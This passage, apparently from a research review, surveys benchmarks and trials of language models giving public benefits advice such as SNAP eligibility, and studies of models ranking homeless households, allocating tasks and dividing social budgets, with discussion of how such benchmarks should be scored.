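In both fields, higher scores on written tasks have coincided with better documents in practice. With a model's help, clinical officers wrote better notes and treatment plans, and law students wrote better memos. The scores have been much worse at predicting what happens after a model gives advice, because that depends on whether people supply the right facts, recognise good advice and act on it.

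Only medicine has measured outcomes for real clients on a large scale. The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* calls the Kenyan trial one of the first in the world to test whether generative AI improves outcomes for patients. The legal trials used students and invented clients, so they measured how AI changes graded assignments but not whether it helps a client avoid eviction or win an appeal.

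Researchers could also gather such evidence in law. A legal aid office could randomly assign advisers to work with or without an AI tool, then count how many clients kept their homes or their benefits. The outcome of a single case is weak evidence of how well a lawyer worked, but with enough clients, randomisation would spread strong and weak cases about evenly between the groups, so a difference in outcomes would be evidence of the tool's effect. If wins and losses are both common, the trial would need far fewer people to detect a difference than one in the Nairobi clinics, where only about 2% of treatments failed.

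## Benchmarks for public benefits advice and eligibility

Someone whose work hours have just been cut may ask whether their food benefits will change. As in law, the answer depends on written rules that differ from place to place and change over time. The adviser also usually has to ask, as a doctor would, for facts the person left out, such as who else lives in the household and whether anyone has a disability.

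Most public benefits benchmarks cover the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), formerly called food stamps, a US federal programme that helps low-income households buy food. States run the programme, ten of them through county or other local offices, so income limits, deadlines and procedures vary.

### Public Benefits Bench

Vals AI's *Public Benefits Bench* (2026) tests whether general-purpose models could be a first point of contact for people with questions about SNAP. Its 459 scenarios cover all 50 states, Guam and the US Virgin Islands. SNAP policy experts validated the rubrics, which have 2,931 criteria, about six per scenario. The published scores come from a random sample of 230 scenarios.

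Vals AI tested twelve models in four conditions, with and without web search and with and without a conversation. GPT-5.5 played the person seeking help in the conversations, and Claude Opus 4.7 graded the answers in all four conditions. The table gives average criterion pass rates for these twelve models in two versions of the benchmark.

| Condition | Version 1 | Version 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Single reply | 41.1% | 28.2% |
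| Single reply with web search | 48.0% | 32.7% |
| Conversation | 48.8% | 52.7% |
| Conversation with web search | 55.0% | 58.4% |

In version 1.1, a conversation with follow-up questions added about 24.5 points to the single-reply score, and web search alone added about 4.5. Vals AI compares this to SNAP offices, where a well-conducted interview is the best way to avoid errors.

The size of the gain is uncertain. In the archived first version of Vals AI's *Public Benefits Bench* (2026), dated 9 June, conversation added only 7.6 points and web search added 6.9. The gain from conversation was larger in the later version, but about three quarters of that increase comes from lower scores for single replies, and it is unclear why those scores fell.

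In the sample conversation on the benchmark's page, a person who no longer qualifies for SNAP asks how long the remaining money will stay on their payment card in Missouri. The simulated client's background contains no personal facts and reads like a list of items from the answer key, including the rule the model needed to find. The client asked all the questions in this conversation, and several were about items on that list. If other scenarios work the same way, part of the 24.5 points comes from the simulated client knowing what the rubric requires, which a real claimant would not.

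On 12 October 2026, Claude Opus 5 had the highest score in the condition with both conversation and web search, at 76.9%, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 (74.9%) and Wonder Full (73.8%). These scores are the percentage of criteria passed, and the percentage of answers that were fully correct was much lower. If each answer had six criteria and failures were independent, Claude Opus 5 would pass all six on about 21% of answers, though the true rate is probably higher.

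The judge agreed with SNAP experts on 80.6% of 124 criteria. It failed 15 criteria that the experts passed and passed seven that they failed, so the scores may be slightly too low. Anthropic made both the judge and four of the top five models. GPT-5.5, which agreed with the experts almost as often (79.8%), could serve as a second judge to check for self-preference.

Speed matters too, because a claimant may be waiting for the answer. Claude Opus 5 took about 30 minutes and cost $3.95 per scenario. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 65.3% but took just over three minutes and cost about a dollar.

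The SNAP experts found that models did worst on local procedures, such as how to replace a payment card or reschedule a missed interview. The Missouri question shows why. The model reported that the state does not publish its rule for removing unused money and keeps its policy memos behind a password. The model then explained the two methods that federal law allows and advised the client to plan for the stricter one. The advice was safe, but the answer met only three of five criteria.

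Models also struggled with questions that combine several rules and with recent changes, such as the limits on immigrants' eligibility in H.R. 1, a federal law of July 2025. The averages for individual topics are less reliable. For instance, models met only 41.2% of the criteria on denied applications, but the sample has three such scenarios.

### Working out who qualifies in New York

Public Benefits Bench mostly tests explanations. *Program Synthesis Dialog Agents for Interactive Decision-Making* (Toles, Balwani and colleagues, 2025) introduces BeNYfits, a benchmark that ends in a yes-or-no decision on eligibility for each programme. It covers 82 programmes in New York City, including tax credits, housing, child care and food assistance. The agent gets the eligibility rules in plain English and asks a simulated household member one question at a time. Once it determines that it has enough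 information, it predicts which programmes the household qualifies for.

For each benefit, Toles and colleagues wrote a short Python program that works out the correct answer from a household's data. They then generated 10,000 households and kept 56 that together cover every path through the programs. This set includes the rare exceptions, which a random sample of the same size would mostly miss. A second set of 25 households is closer to the city's real population.

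In the second set, only 15.5% of the decisions are "eligible", so an agent that always answered "ineligible" would be right 84.5% of the time. Toles and colleagues therefore scored agents by F1 instead of accuracy. With step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4o averaged 35.7 over the two sets, slightly below random guessing at 36.3. It often stopped before it had the necessary facts, or asked only about the person it was talking to and not about the rest of the family.

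Toles and colleagues raised the score to 55.6 by having GPT-4o first turn each programme's rules into code. The agent runs the code with an empty record. When the code needs a fact that the record lacks, the agent asks for it, stores the reply and runs the code again. The number of questions stayed almost the same, at about 16 per household. Staff can also inspect the code before anyone uses the agent. But the code cannot handle a reply such as "I don't know", which is common when people talk about a relative's income.

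These results are for old models. A person who did the agent's job got 89.7% of 39 decisions right. The person made the mistakes rather than the simulated client, so newer agents have plenty of room to improve before reaching the benchmark's limit.

### Turning benefit rules into code

If models could reliably translate policy manuals into code, agencies could update their eligibility systems faster when the rules change. For *AI-Powered Rules as Code* (Digital Benefits Network, 2025), two teams at Georgetown University tested whether models can do this with the rules for SNAP and Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people with low incomes. They ran four experiments between mid-2024 and early 2025, mainly with GPT-4o.

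In one study, GPT-4o answered questions using state policy manuals, some of them more than 1,000 pages long. Two reviewers rated the answers from 1 to 5. Average accuracy was above 4 for every state and programme, but completeness was never above 3.2. In the worst answer, GPT-4o wrote that people in Georgia had to be between 53 and 59 to get SNAP, apparently presenting a detail from a work rule as a condition for everyone. The reviewers were not experts in the states' policies, so they may have missed subtler mistakes.

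GPT-4o did better when it only had to fill in a form. The researchers listed the rules that every SNAP programme needs, such as the income limit for each household size, and asked for the values in Georgia, Pennsylvania and Texas. From memory, the model got none of the income and asset limits right, though it did well on rules that are the same nationwide. With excerpts from the manuals, it filled in nearly everything correctly. One error was in how long Georgia approves benefits before a household must renew. The excerpts didn't include the relevant passage, and the model gave a wrong value instead of leaving the field blank.

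In the last and most ambitious experiment, GPT-4o wrote a program to decide whether a SNAP applicant in Georgia has to register for work. The researchers compared a short prompt, a detailed prompt and a chain of steps from summary to outline to code. The Digital Benefits Network concludes that models do better with detailed prompts and simple rules, and that people must review the results. It also notes that there was no standard set of test cases from policy experts. With such a set, a benchmark could run the generated code on hundreds of invented applicants and count the wrong decisions, which is a much better test than reading the code.

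### What a chatbot does to caseworkers' answers

Many people get help with benefits from nonprofit caseworkers. These caseworkers advise on a dozen or more programmes, so they cannot know each one as well as the government staff who decide SNAP cases know SNAP. Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026) measured how a chatbot's suggestions change nonprofit caseworkers' answers in *LLMs in social services*.

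The researchers first built a set of 770 multiple-choice questions about CalFresh, California's version of SNAP. They used national data on mistakes agencies made in real SNAP cases between 2017 and 2022, and had GPT-4 write questions about the common ones. According to *SNAP scenarios*, a description of the dataset by Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, SNAP quality control auditors chose the questions from more than 3,400 candidates. At least two auditors checked each answer.

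The experiment used 89 of these questions. In mid-2025, 125 caseworkers from nonprofits in Los Angeles answered 45 questions each, and the researchers asked them not to look anything up. A randomly chosen 31 worked without suggestions, while the other 94 saw a chatbot's suggestion with every question. GPT-4o and a smaller version of it had written these suggestions in advance. The researchers controlled how many were wrong, so they could study chatbots of any accuracy from 53% to 100%, including more accurate ones than existed at the time.

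| Chatbot | Suggestions correct, average | Caseworkers' accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49.0% |
| Low quality (53–73% correct) | 63% | 57.1% |
| Medium quality (80–93%) | 87% | 73.2% |
| High quality (96–100%) | 98% | 76.3% |

The caseworkers' unaided score of 49% is well above the 20% to 25% expected from guessing. The questions concentrate on points that trained government staff get wrong, and in their own work caseworkers can check a manual or ask a colleague, so the score does not mean that they give wrong advice half the time.

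Caseworkers' accuracy rose by 27 points with the best chatbots, but most of that gain was already there with medium-quality ones. From medium to high quality, the chatbots improved by 11 points and the caseworkers by only three. Gosciak and colleagues call this the "AI underreliance plateau". Even when every suggestion was correct, caseworkers got only 65% of the hard questions right.

Wrong suggestions did a lot of damage. The next table covers the 35 questions that had both a correct and a wrong suggestion.

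| Questions | No suggestion | Correct suggestion | Wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (4) | 75.0% | 85.4% | 29.7% |
| Medium (11) | 53.9% | 79.1% | 22.2% |
| Hard (20) | 22.4% | 67.7% | 13.2% |

From these figures, one can estimate how accurate a chatbot must be before it helps more than it harms:

**break-even accuracy = loss from a wrong suggestion ÷ (gain from a correct one + loss from a wrong one)**

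For hard questions this is 9.2 ÷ (45.3 + 9.2), or about 17%. For easy questions it is 45.3 ÷ (10.4 + 45.3), or about 81%. A mediocre chatbot could therefore help caseworkers with hard questions and still make them worse at easy ones. The contrast is probably somewhat exaggerated. There were only four easy questions, and the researchers sorted questions by how well the unaided group did on them, so lucky guesses made some look easier than they were.

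Gosciak and colleagues attribute the plateau to a lack of trust, but the more basic problem seems to be that caseworkers could not tell good suggestions from bad ones. Caseworkers' estimates of the chatbot's accuracy barely correlated with its real accuracy (0.04). More trust would have raised their scores with the best chatbots but would also have led them to accept more wrong suggestions from less accurate ones. The researchers suggest telling caseworkers how accurate the chatbot is, or quoting the policy word for word, which would let them check a particular answer. The suggestions in the experiment had no citations.

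### A test task on medical transport

One question from the experiment shows what a good benefits task could look like. A CalFresh client wants to deduct the cost of travelling to a medical appointment. A deduction lowers the income that SNAP counts, which can raise the monthly benefit. According to Gosciak and colleagues, the deduction is valid for a client aged 60 or over who receives SSI or RSDI (federal payments that go mostly to older or disabled people), but not for a client aged 22 to 59 who is not legally disabled. Changing the client's gender or employment makes no difference.

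A builder could turn this into four versions of the same task.

| Version | What the model learns at the start | Correct response |
|---|---|---|
| A | The client is a man of 68 who receives SSI and does not work | The deduction is valid |
| B | The client is a man of 45 with no legal disability | The deduction is not valid |
| C | The client is a woman of 68 who receives SSI and has a job | The deduction is valid |
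| D | Nothing about the client | Ask about age and disability, then answer |

Version C tests whether irrelevant facts change the model's answer. Experts would also have to decide cases in between, such as a 45-year-old who receives disability payments.

Caseworkers struggled with questions whose answers depended on the client's circumstances. Unaided, they answered the experiment's four such questions correctly 33.1% of the time, compared with 50.6% for the other questions. When given a wrong suggestion, they answered the four correctly only 6.9% of the time.

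### What carries over from medicine and law

Each task should specify a place and a date, as Vals AI's legal research questions do. "Can my client deduct this?" would become "Can my client in California deduct this in October 2026?" The answer key should cite the section of the state manual that supports each answer, so that reviewers can find the affected tasks when a rule changes. If a state keeps its procedures private, the benchmark's builder could get the document from the agency and put it in the model's folder, as Harvey does with a client's contracts. The Georgetown results suggest that models may leave out important parts of a long manual even when they have it, and a benchmark could measure how often this happens.

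Rubrics also carry over, provided that the right experts write them. Quality control auditors are a good choice because they look for mistakes in real cases. A written answer is a harder test than a multiple-choice question. Nava, a company that built a chatbot for caseworkers in Los Angeles, got 85% of the experiment's 89 questions right with the options and 76% without them. For version D, a rubric might contain these criteria:

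| Criterion | Who or what checks it |
|---|---|
| Asks for the client's age and disability status before deciding | LLM judge |
| Reaches the right decision for this client | Code |
| Explains that the decision depends on age or disability | LLM judge |
| Links to a California source that was in force on the date | Code for the link and date, LLM judge or expert for the content |
| Does not promise a specific increase in benefits | LLM judge |

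The criterion for a correct decision should be critical, so that a clear explanation cannot make up for a wrong answer. Making every criterion critical would be too strict here, because a claimant who gets the right decision but not a link still has most of what they need.

HealthBench already gives credit for asking about missing facts, but it stops before the user replies. A benefits benchmark should continue until the model decides. The simulated client should know only the client's circumstances, and should not volunteer them. DAPLab, a research group at Columbia University, does this in a benchmark for tax returns, where a simulated taxpayer holds back some facts and answers only the specific question asked. The score can also discourage needless questions. In BeNYfits it is:

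**turn-weighted F1 = F1 ÷ (1 + number of questions ÷ 100)**

An agent with an F1 of 55.6 that asks an average of 16.5 questions scores 47.7. The penalty for asking questions is mild, which seems right when leaving one out could mean someone misses a benefit.

Benefits benchmarks can hold back some questions, as benchmarks in other fields do, in case the shared ones leak into training data. Gosciak and colleagues share 500 questions with people who register and keep 270 back. Because benefits rules depend on personal facts, builders can also guard against memorisation with less work by changing those facts. A model that has only memorised that medical transport is deductible will answer wrongly when the client's age changes from 68 to 45. Builders can produce many such variants from one question, although experts must confirm which changes affect the answer.

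Checking answers with code suits benefits work even better than medicine, because many eligibility rules are already close to code. A short program could calculate the answer for every combination of age and disability, and Toles and colleagues took this approach for 82 benefit programmes. If the agent can also enter the deduction in a test case file, code can confirm the entry and check that nothing else changed. Experts need to review the program, because one misread rule would make the answer key wrong for every client the rule affects. Code also cannot settle questions of judgement, such as whether two people who share a flat count as one household.

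### What a benefits benchmark has to add

Legal benchmarks can specialise in one jurisdiction, but a national benefits chatbot will get the same question from people in every state. Propel, which makes an app for SNAP recipients, tests this with paired questions in *Building a SNAP LLM eval*. In one pair, someone who lost their job two months ago and has no income asks whether $10,000 in the bank rules them out. The expected answer is that they cannot get SNAP in Texas but can in California. In *AI models are getting dramatically better at complex policy questions*, Guarino put one question about asset limits to about 45 models and found marked improvement over time. The question is hard partly because websites contradict each other, and 37 states and Washington, DC, apply no asset limit to most applicants.

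A model that always answers "yes" would get half the marks on Propel's pair if each question counted separately. Giving credit only when both answers are right would bring its score to zero. Builders should also report results by state. Public Benefits Bench has many questions about California and New York but only a handful for many other states, so a good overall score is weak evidence of how well a model would serve someone in Wyoming.

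Some mistakes in benefits work also do more harm than others. If a chatbot wrongly tells the 68-year-old that she cannot deduct her fares, she may never claim, and nobody will notice the money she lost. If it wrongly tells the 45-year-old that he can, the agency may catch the mistake, or it may overpay him and later demand the money back. Toles and colleagues advise anyone who deploys such a system to weigh false refusals against false acceptances.

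F1 and accuracy do not show this difference well. On the 305 decisions in the first BeNYfits set, the best GPT-4o agent was right 63.3% of the time. Its precision and recall imply that it wrongly refused about 89 claims and wrongly accepted about 23. A benchmark could report both numbers and combine them in a cost:

**cost per case = (wrongful denials × cost of a denial + wrongful approvals × cost of an approval) ÷ cases**

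If a wrongful denial counts three times as much as a wrongful approval, the agent's weighted error is (89 × 3 + 23) ÷ 305, or 0.95 per case. An agent with the two error counts reversed would have the same accuracy but a weighted error of 0.52. The factor of three is only an example. Choosing it is a policy decision, like deciding who should get scarce help first, so a benchmark should let each agency enter its own value.

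Finally, the person who reads the answer may be unable to check it. A law firm partner can review a memo and a doctor can reject a suggested drug, but most claimants have no such training. Experienced caseworkers could not judge the chatbot's accuracy, and claimants would probably find it even harder. The Georgetown researchers also found that chatbots often gave wrong information in a confident tone.

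A rubric can address some of this. Propel has an LLM judge check whether a reply about a $3,000 overpayment is readable at a sixth-grade level. Other criteria could require the model to say which part of its answer it could not confirm and whom to ask. The Missouri reply did both, and a rubric for claimants should credit that even though the reply never found the state's rule.

A trial with claimants is needed to test whether such wording protects people, and it could be modelled on the caseworker experiment. Researchers could show claimants correct and incorrect replies, with and without a source or a warning, and count how many would go on to apply.

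## Policy choices that have no agreed answer

A benchmark can mark an answer right or wrong if the question is whether a 68-year-old can deduct her fares to the doctor, because that depends on a rule. But suppose two homeless families need the only available flat. Two caseworkers may agree that one family is in more danger and that the other would benefit more, and still disagree about who should get it. More facts would not settle the matter, because their disagreement is about values.

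Some policy tasks do have correct answers. In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Abilities to Process and Understand Technical Policy Reports*, Abdurahaman, Puri and colleagues (2026) had models sort claims about research reports into six categories of truthfulness. The models were right 48% to 54% of the time, which is clearly a weakness because the reports determine the answers. Other researchers have asked models to ration housing or divide a budget, tasks for which no document determines the answer.

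### Ranking homeless households in St. Louis

US homelessness services must consider vulnerability when they allocate scarce housing. St. Louis has used two scoring systems for this: the VI-SPDAT, a questionnaire about housing history, health and social support, and the RMFS, which scores medical frailty. *Street-Level AI* (Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models would rank the same households in a similar order.

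A model compared two households' answers at a time and chose one for more intensive help, and software turned these choices into a ranking. The data covered 325 single adults, 698 families and 561 young people. To keep the records confidential, the team used only two small models that it could run on its own computers, and each produced every ranking twice.

| Rank correlation | Single adults | Families | Young people |
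|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, first run with second run | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.20 |
| DeepSeek 7B, first run with second run | 0.48 | 0.28 | 0.03 |
| Llama 3 8B with VI-SPDAT (two runs) | −0.18, −0.19 | −0.07, −0.20 | −0.15, −0.16 |
| DeepSeek 7B with VI-SPDAT (two runs) | 0.12, 0.07 | 0.22, 0.17 | 0.06, 0.04 |

A household's place in the queue would have depended heavily on which run the agency used. Some of the models' apparent criteria also look arbitrary. In one of Llama's rankings of families, "couch-hopping" had more influence than any other answer about a household, while "couch-surfing", which means the same thing, had a slight effect in the opposite direction. This is a warning sign more than a firm result, because only a few families may have used either phrase.

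Critics consider the VI-SPDAT questionnaire too simple and biased against some groups, so the models' low agreement with it does not prove that the models misjudged need. But Pokharel and colleagues point out that such scoring systems result from a social and political process. A model that does not follow them departs from a policy the community adopted.

The team also checked which ranking best predicted who received intensive help. Among single adults, VI-SPDAT ranked a person who received it above one who did not about 69% of the time, compared with 62% for Llama and 52% for DeepSeek. Chance would give 50%. For families and young people, no ranking exceeded 57%. Caseworkers use their own judgement and can only offer housing that is available at the time, so even a sensible ranking would predict their decisions imperfectly.

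In a separate experiment, eight models, including GPT-4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, chose between households in ten pairs that 458 members of the public had already judged. One household would get long-term transitional housing and the other an emergency shelter. When the models saw only each household's predicted risk of becoming homeless again, GPT-3.5 nearly always favoured the household at higher risk, and the other seven favoured the one at lower risk. When they saw only facts such as income and disability, their choices on each pair were stable but followed different principles from one pair to the next. The public had been similarly inconsistent, but the models' resemblance to untrained people is weak evidence that they are suited to work that trained caseworkers do.

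All of these models are now old, and the two in the ranking test were small even by 2025 standards. Newer models may well be more consistent, and researchers could check this by repeating the tests.

### Efficiency against equality

Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard*, had 20 models distribute work. In each of 63 simulations, a model assigns 50 tasks, one at a time, to twelve recipients of unequal ability. Each task stands for a chance to work. Giving most tasks to the ablest recipients gets more done for the cost, but leaves others with little. The score combines the two aims:

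**score = (1 − Gini coefficient) × return on investment**

The Gini coefficient is 0 when everyone gets the same number of tasks and approaches 1 when one recipient gets them all. Return on investment is the number of successes divided by their cost. The researchers also tried some simple rules that need no language model.

| Who or what assigns the tasks | Equality (1 − Gini) | Efficiency | Score |
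|---|---|---|---|
| Rule: whoever has had the fewest tasks | 0.959 | 38.90 | 36.46 |
| Rule: the most efficient recipients | 0.250 | 122.19 | 31.24 |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 (best model) | 0.594 | 53.89 | 30.13 |
| Random choice | 0.817 | 33.80 | 27.63 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 (13th) | 0.525 | 48.20 | 24.20 |
| GPT-5, high reasoning (20th) | 0.415 | 44.26 | 17.97 |

Shi and colleagues conclude that most models put productivity ahead of equality. However, the efficiency rule was far more productive than any model, and random choice outscored 15 of the 20 models. GPT-5 achieved half the equality of random choice, with a modest gain in efficiency. This looks more like difficulty in finding the most productive recipients than a firm preference for productivity. The researchers found that strong chat models tended to rely more on recipients' initial ratings than on their actual results.

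The choice of formula is also a value judgement, which the experiment cannot settle. The score multiplies the two measures, so doubling equality makes up for halving efficiency. If it squared the equality term instead, the published averages suggest that the efficiency rule would fall from above all 20 models to the bottom, about level with GPT-5.

Changing the instructions easily changed the models' choices. In a test of ten models, threatening penalties for inequality raised the equality measure by 0.08 on average, and so did promising rewards for fairness. The threat raised Claude Sonnet 4's score from 0.49 to 0.72. Some change is reasonable, because a threat indicates what the user wants. It is more worrying that DeepSeek-V3 fell from 0.59 to 0.45 when it had to explain each choice in a single sentence, since a length limit has nothing to do with fairness.

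The models date from 2025 or earlier, and the recipients were smaller language models, which do not need an income. The results are therefore weak evidence of how a current model would treat people who need an income.

### Social budgets for Spain and Germany

*Social Policy of Large Language Models* (Benavides Cantos and Garrido-Merchán, April 2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok-4 each to divide every country's social budget among twelve areas, six times per country. All four models already had successors by then.

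| Area | Average of the four models | Approximate actual share |
|---|---|---|
| Pensions and older people | 15.3% (Spain), 14.1% (Germany) | 40–45% |
| Health | 18.6% | 25–30% |
| Employment | 11.2% | 5–6% |
| Housing | 8.7% (Spain), 8.2% (Germany) | 1–3% |
| Family and children | 5.9% | 8–10% |

Benavides Cantos and Garrido-Merchán attribute the gaps to training data, in which housing and youth unemployment get more attention than pensions. The prompt may also have contributed, because it listed the housing crisis and youth unemployment among Spain's problems, and housing shortages among Germany's. The models also had to fund education and the environment, which are not in the list of actual shares. Across just the five areas in the table, pensions get about a quarter of the models' money and half of actual spending, so the models underfund them by a factor of about two instead of three.

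Actual spending is also a questionable answer key. It reflects pension promises that governments made decades ago, and some voters might prefer to spend more on housing. But a government could hardly cut pensions to 8% of the budget, as GPT-4o proposed, without breaking promises to people who have already paid in. A better test would list the payments the law requires and have the model divide the rest.

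The study is more informative about consistency. Claude gave pensions in Spain between 24% and 26% in every run, but its figure for Germany ranged from 15% to 26%. DeepSeek's share for health in Spain ranged from 7% to 24%. GPT-4o and DeepSeek proposed almost the same budget for both countries, although the prompts described different problems. A finance ministry of any political leaning would have reason to worry about budgets that vary this much between runs or barely change when the country's problems do.

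### Homelessness policy in four cities

Le Coz, Liu and colleagues wrote 170 scenarios about homelessness policy for *What Would an LLM Do?* (2025). Barcelona, Johannesburg, South Bend in Indiana, and Macau have 40 scenarios each, and the other ten are not tied to any city. Each scenario has four policy options. Two experts in each city except Macau ranked the options in ten local scenarios, and were told that there was no single correct answer.

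| City | GPT-4.1 and an expert make the same first choice (average) | The two experts make the same first choice |
|---|---|---|
| Barcelona | 50% | 50% |
| Johannesburg | 55% | 50% |
| South Bend | 50% | 20% |

GPT-4.1, now an old model, agreed with the experts at least as often as they agreed with each other. With four options, two people choosing at random would agree 25% of the time, so the South Bend experts effectively had no shared view for the model to match. Each city had only ten scenarios, so each one changes the experts' agreement rate by ten percentage points.

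The experts more often chose policies that build skills or social ties, while GPT-4.1 more often chose policies that protect people from immediate danger. For people living in their cars in South Bend, GPT-4.1 chose a monitored car park, while the expert chose grants to help them move into stable rooms. Le Coz and colleagues then simulated three Barcelona scenarios and found that the model's policies met people's needs slightly better than the experts' did. But the simulation covered only two months, which favours quick protection over help that takes longer to work. GPT-4.1 had also written most of the scenarios, so an expert's preferred option may not have been on the list.

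### What a benchmark can measure without an answer key

Stability is the easiest property to test, because comparing repeated runs needs no answer key. An unstable model is unsuitable under any theory of fairness, but a stable model could still be unfair, for example if it always ranked households alphabetically.

A benchmark can also test whether a model's answer changes when details that everyone agrees are irrelevant change, such as the order of the households or the choice between two synonyms. *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026) reports that adding emotional but irrelevant context to everyday moral situations moved models' judgements by more than 30% in some cases. The builder of such a test needs agreement only on what should make no difference, which is far easier to get than agreement on who should be housed first.

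Another option is to report agreement with a named group. *Fair Like Us?* (Han, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) gave models the same questions about dividing treasure that 150 people had answered. The models matched individual answers 55% to 67% of the time. More capable models did no better, with GPT-5.6 Terra scoring 61% and the small Phi-4-14B scoring 67%. Agreement was highest where people agreed with one another, so the group's own level of agreement should be reported alongside the score.

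A model that matches the majority's choices can also hide how much people disagree. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2025) compared people's choices between two patients who need the same kidney with those of several models, all now old. About 17% of the human answers went against the majority, compared with 0.2% to 6% of the models' answers. The models also rarely expressed indecision when given the option, for example by choosing to flip a coin. A hospital ethics committee that consulted such a model would get little sign that a case was controversial.

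Legal limits provide an answer key for part of the decision. If the law requires an agency to consider vulnerability, stay within its budget or ignore an applicant's religion, a benchmark can count violations. Code could check the budget, and comparing pairs of applicants who differ only in religion would reveal unequal treatment. Many rankings of applicants could pass all these checks, and the agency would still have to choose among them.

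### Why choosing the experts can settle the dispute

Experts write the answer keys for medical and legal benchmarks. They sometimes disagree, but they usually share a standard. Doctors who argue about a dose all want the patient to recover, and a court can settle what a statute means. In housing, people disagree about the standard itself. Homelessness services in the US give priority to the most vulnerable, while medical triage often favours the patients who would benefit most. If everyone on a panel supports the same principle, the choice of panel determines which answers count as correct.

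Research on fair division has not produced a single standard either. In one question from Han and colleagues, four pirates share a treasure. One pirate values the whole treasure at $236 and receives a share worth $73. That share meets the standard of proportionality because it is more than a quarter of the total. But if the same pirate values someone else's share at $90, the division fails the standard of envy-freeness, which requires that nobody prefer another person's share. An expert can explain both standards but cannot prove that one should take priority.

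*Can Large Language Models Become Policy Refinement Partners?* (Ke, Zhou and Zhao, 2025) applied medicine's blind expert review to Chinese social security policy. For each of ten research papers, three experts ranked the paper's own human-written recommendations against those of GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1. DeepSeek-R1 ranked first for nine papers, and GPT-4o ranked last for nine. For a paper on delivery riders, DeepSeek-R1 proposed linking people's contribution records to priority for school places and public housing. The experts ranked its recommendations first, but a rider who cannot afford the contributions might well rank them last. The rankings reflect the preferences of three specialists, and a different panel could reverse them.

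One way around this is to grade the reasoning rather than the verdict. *MoReBench* (2025) grades answers to 1,000 moral cases against 23,018 expert-written criteria, such as whether an answer identifies the relevant considerations and explains how it weighs them. But experts still choose which considerations count. Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, found that 44% of the human rubrics broke the benchmark's own rule on generality, and that rewriting them raised models' scores by 18.4 points on average.

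Zhu and Lazar also had models write rubrics, which covered most of the experts' points and added many others. Even Mistral 7B, a small and old model, covered 85.7% of the experts' content. Listing considerations therefore seems easy for models, so a high score for it is weak evidence that a model can weigh them well.

### Several keys and recorded disagreement

These objections rule out a single answer key presented as neutral, but builders can make the choice of values explicit. A housing benchmark could have one key that puts the most vulnerable first, another that favours the largest expected benefit, and a third based on the city's own scoring system, and report how often a model's answers match each. Pokharel and colleagues do something similar by reporting which of two principles a model follows without calling either correct.

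An agency could also choose the principle itself and state it in the instruction. If a city council decides that the household at the highest risk of returning to homelessness comes first, many of the paired choices have a right answer. The benchmark then tests whether a model applies the city's policy, much as it would test an eligibility rule, and the value judgement stays with elected officials.

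Where no such decision exists, a panel could include caseworkers, officials and people who have been homeless, and the benchmark could publish every vote. If nearly everyone agrees on a case, a model that disagrees should at least have to give a good reason. If the panel splits evenly, the rubric could give credit for explaining the disagreement but not for picking a side. Someone must still choose the panel, but outsiders can see who sat on it and recalculate the scores with different members.

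The benchmark would have to report a separate score for each answer key. Suppose two keys give opposite answers on every pair of households. A model that always follows one key scores 100% on that key and 0% on the other, while a model that guesses at random scores about 50% on both. Both models average about 50%, so a leaderboard that showed only the average would rank them about equally, even though one of them applies a consistent policy.
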